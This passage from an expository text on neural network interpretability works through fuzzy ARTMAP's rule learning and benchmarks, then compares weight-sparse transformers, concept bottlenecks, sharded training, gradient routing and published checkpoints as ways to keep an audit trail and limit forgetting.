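These 2M numbers always add up to M. Next, the network looks for the category j with the highest choice value:

T_j = |I ∧ w_j| / (α + |w_j|)

Here w_j is the category's list of weights, ∧ takes the smaller number at each position, the bars mean the sum of a list, and α is a small positive number. The chosen category must then pass the vigilance test:

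|I ∧ w_j| / M ≥ ρ

The left side measures how well the input matches the category, and the vigilance ρ sets the minimum match. If the category fails, the network tries the next best one, and if none passes, it opens a new category with weights equal to I. If a category passes but predicts the wrong outcome, the network rules it out by raising ρ just above that category's match, then searches again. Once a category passes and predicts the right outcome, its weights become I ∧ w_j.

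Suppose the network receives a patient's age divided by 100 and blood pressure divided by 200, with ρ set to 0.8.

| Patient | Coded input | Match with category 1 | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, pressure 120 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4) | – | Survived | Category 1 opens |
| Age 40, pressure 140 | (0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.85 | Survived | Category 1 widens |
| Age 80, pressure 100 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.6 | Died | Category 2 opens |
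| Age 30, pressure 130 | (0.3, 0.65, 0.7, 0.35) | 0.85 | Died | Category 3 opens |

After the second patient, category 1 has the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3). The first two are the lower limits for age and pressure, and subtracting the last two from 1 gives the upper limits, 0.4 and 0.7. We can therefore read the category as the rule "if the patient is between 20 and 40 and has a blood pressure between 120 and 140, predict survival."

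The third patient is too different from category 1, so the network creates a new category and leaves the first rule unchanged. The fourth patient falls within the first rule's limits but died. The network raises ρ above 0.85, finds no suitable category, and stores the case as an exception in category 3. For a later patient with the same readings as the fourth, categories 1 and 3 both match fully, and α makes the network choose category 3 because it is narrower. A doctor who read only the first rule would therefore get that prediction wrong.

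Learning can only lower a category's weights, so its ranges can widen but never narrow. The vigilance test also limits the ranges' combined width to M(1 − ρ), or 0.4 in the example, of which category 1 already takes up 0.3. Grossberg describes a 1987 simulation of an earlier ART network that shows why the matching step matters. A pattern that appeared twice in a repeating sequence kept switching between two categories without the matching step but stayed in one with it.

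The rules are a good record of what the network learned, but the weights still don't show where a rule came from. Category 1 would have the same weights if two hundred survivors, rather than two, had fallen within its limits.

### Benchmark results

In one of Carpenter and Grossberg's tests, the network had to learn which points in a square lay inside a circle covering half the square's area. They trained it with one pass through the data, and then with as many passes as it needed to classify every training point correctly.

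| Training points | Training accuracy, one pass | Test accuracy, one pass | Categories, one pass | Test accuracy, repeated passes | Categories, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 88.6% | 12 | 89.0% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 92.5% | 21 | 95.0% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | 96.7% | 50 | 98.3% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 98.8% | 98.0% | 121 | 99.5% | 254 |

Backpropagation networks in an earlier study needed about 5,000 passes to reach 90 per cent accuracy. This result allows a fair comparison of speed but not of accuracy, because the study stopped training each network at 90 per cent to avoid overfitting.

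The one-pass training results also show that ARTMAP can forget. With the settings used here, the network always classifies a point correctly just after learning it, so any training errors at the end of the pass must come from later learning. When trained on 10,000 points, it got about 230 wrong at the end. That is a far smaller share than in McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment, but here the points arrived in random order, which also reduces forgetting in an ordinary network.

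Carpenter and Grossberg also tested fuzzy ARTMAP on 20,000 distorted images of capital letters, each described by 16 measurements. Single networks classified 90 to 94 per cent of the test letters correctly, compared with at most 82.7 per cent for an earlier rule-learning method. On handwritten digits, several fuzzy ARTMAP networks voting on each answer scored about 97 per cent after one or two passes through the training data, while backpropagation scored 96 per cent after 100 passes. In 1992 Goodman and colleagues used fuzzy ARTMAP to predict how long pneumonia patients would stay in hospital.

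### Growing rule lists and noisy data

The letter networks created up to about 1,070 categories, each with a range for each of 16 measurements, which makes up to about 17,000 ranges to read. On MNIST, each rule would have a range for each of the 784 pixels, and "pixel 300 is between 0.2 and 0.7" means little to a person. Rules like those in the example are readable because doctors already understand age and blood pressure.

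Noisy data make the list grow faster. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1995) acknowledge that fast learning treats every training case as a potentially important exception, so categories can multiply. The pneumonia data would probably have this effect, because many patients who died must have had much the same findings as patients who survived.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore describe a version with a maximum number of categories. Once it reaches the maximum, the network stops opening new categories after wrong predictions and gradually adjusts how strongly each existing category predicts each outcome. In one of their tests, a capped version with 20 categories estimated probabilities slightly better than an uncapped version that averaged 26.

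But the cap also makes forgetting possible again. In their experiments, each new case moved the link between a category and an outcome 1 per cent of the way towards what had just happened. If a category had always predicted survival, 69 deaths in a row would halve the strength of that link. Much of ARTMAP's protection against forgetting thus comes from being able to add categories.

The rules also depend on the order of the training data. Carpenter and Grossberg trained five networks on the same 1,000 points from the circle task, each in a different random order. Test accuracy ranged from 85.9 to 92.4 per cent, and the number of categories from 15 to 23. A vote among the five networks scored 93.9 per cent, but an auditor would then have to read five different sets of rules.

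Grossberg lists dozens of industrial uses of ART, including a system that Boeing used to find existing aircraft parts with similar designs. Carpenter and Grossberg say the system's inventory held 16 million parts. This is good evidence that ART can sort very large collections, but retrieving similar parts is much easier than writing text or recognising objects in photographs. None of these results shows that fuzzy ARTMAP can match modern networks on such tasks.

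### Four ways to keep part of the record

Other designs keep backpropagation and restore only part of the audit trail. The table separates the two ways of tying data to a location.

| Design | Record it helps with | Main cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Content | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Concept bottleneck | Content | Concept labels, sometimes accuracy | Language models with 8 billion parameters |
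| Training on separate shards | Origin | Less data for each network | ImageNet photographs |
| Gradient routing | Origin, for chosen topics | Topic labels, some accuracy | Language model with 0.7 billion parameters |
| Published checkpoints and data order | Origin and loss | Storage and disclosure | Language models with 32 billion parameters |

### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

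To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it with every other component fixed at its average value. These sets, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

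The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour outside the cases used to find it.

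Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones, because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changes to a readable component in the first would carry over to the second. This partly worked in two examples, but they call the results preliminary.

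### How much of a sparse model is readable

Circuits cover only the tasks that someone chose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled individual nonzero weights from the models' MLP blocks. They set each weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text with

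recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

L_0 is the normal loss, L_off is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and keeping it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.001, recovery is 0.9. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75, and recovery could be no more than 0.25 when the weight was kept only where the rule did not apply. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half the text.

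In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15 per cent of the sampled weights reliably passed, compared with 9.6 per cent in a sparse model trained on simple stories and 1.5 per cent in its dense counterpart. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, only 0.4 per cent did. Sparse training helps, but a list of these rules would still omit most of the nonzero weights. Each rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

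The small circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 components were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

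In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have used the first name. Many of the extracted circuits nearly always failed on those same-gender sentences.

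Drori attributes these failures to the search, not to sparse training. Drori also set removed components to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. A commenter on the post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of components, as parameter decomposition does. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter search, the 16-fold difference is better evidence that sparse models contain small circuits that can do a task than that the models use those circuits.

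### Supervising the middle layer

A concept bottleneck gives some hidden units the target values that ordinary training lacks. The network first predicts a list of named concepts, then calculates its output from those predictions alone. Its loss adds the two kinds of error:

loss = output error + λ × (sum of concept errors)

In a pneumonia network, one unit might have to predict "severe breathing difficulty" and another "signs of shock". A doctor who disagreed with one of these values could correct it and see how the predicted risk changed.

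Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the bird photographs, which covered 200 species and 112 concepts, the error rate rose from 17.5 per cent to 19.9 per cent when they trained both stages together, and to about 24 per cent when they trained them separately.

Concept units can carry unintended information. Suppose the unit for shock outputs 0.05 for most patients without shock, but 0.10 for those who also have asthma. A doctor would read both values as "no shock". But if the next weight is −20, the unit lowers the risk score by 1 for the first group and by 2 for the second, so a unit labeled "shock" also passes on information about asthma.

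Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage in 2021. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and left all the 4s and 5s out of the data. Both concepts were false for every image, yet the network did much better than guessing.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the next layer removes most of this hidden channel, though the network may become less accurate if the concepts leave out something useful. Unlike most other methods, rounding would also guarantee the pneumonia team that the output could depend on pregnancy only through the listed concepts, which would be few enough for the team to test every combination. The layers that predict the concepts would be just as hard to read as before.

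### Giving training data a place in the network

Sharded training divides the data into separate parts, trains a network on each part and combines the networks' predictions. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a record, the hospital has to retrain only the network that used it. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues developed a version that also saves intermediate stages of training. They reported that deletion was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for a set of shopping records. For ImageNet, it was 1.36 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

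Sharding gives a reliable but coarse record of where a learned pattern came from. If only one of ten pneumonia networks scored pregnancy as protective, the pattern must have come from that network's share of about 985 patients. But all ten would probably learn the asthma pattern, so the record would not narrow down which patients it came from. Sharding also makes rare patterns harder to learn, since 20 pregnant patients split across ten networks would leave about two in each.

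Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, assigns data to parts of a single network. It multiplies each example's gradient by a mask:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η m(x) g(t)

The mask m(x) is 1 for weights that example x may change and 0 for the rest. A hospital could let records from pregnant patients change only the weights of two hidden units, then delete those units to see which predictions depended on what the network learned from those records.

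Developers have mainly used the method to remove dangerous knowledge. In 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to chosen parameters, and then deleted those parameters. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

Someone must choose and label the topic before training, so the method would not have helped with a pattern nobody suspected. Other weights can also learn the topic from unlabeled examples. The mask records only which weights the data were allowed to change, so the auditor still has to find out what the network learned there.

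### Publishing the training run

The last approach keeps more of the network's training history without changing its design. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, along with their training data, the order of the data and 154 checkpoints (versions saved during training) for each model. The Allen Institute for AI has since released training data and checkpoints for models with 32 billion parameters.

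Many tests for lost patterns need earlier versions of a network, which checkpoints provide. An auditor could ask each version of a Pythia model the same question and find where it stopped giving the right answer. For most of the run, consecutive versions are 1,000 steps apart, and each step used 1,024 passages of text. About a million passages could therefore have contributed to the change, so Pythia's release is much less detailed than a full execution trace. The auditor could repeat those 1,000 steps to narrow the search, but would still have to estimate which passages mattered.

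Storage is not a serious obstacle, since 154 versions of the largest Pythia model take up about 3.7 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A hospital could not publish its patients' records, but it could keep the same history privately. Keeping this history, publicly or privately, doesn't make the weights easier to read, and people can't find what a model has forgotten from its checkpoints unless they test for it.

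### Whether readability prevents forgetting

Fuzzy ARTMAP's rules are both readable and fairly stable because a new case changes the weights of only one category. But a readable model can still forget. The earlier model with the output w1x1 + w2x2 is very easy to read, yet it lost half of its answer to task A while learning task B. A concept bottleneck could forget in the same way because its named units share weights. Gao and colleagues did not test whether their sparse models forget less when they learn tasks in sequence.

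A system can also be stable without being readable. The nearest-neighbour method, which stores its cases, is one example. Replay can preserve a network's old answers while leaving its weights as hard to interpret as before.

Grossberg is therefore right that one design can reduce both problems, but readability alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Separate weights for each category protect ARTMAP, but they also limit what it can learn from each case. In the example, ARTMAP couldn't combine the 80-year-old patient's data with the younger patients' data to learn about 60-year-olds, whereas a backpropagation network could have used all four patients to adjust a single weight for age.
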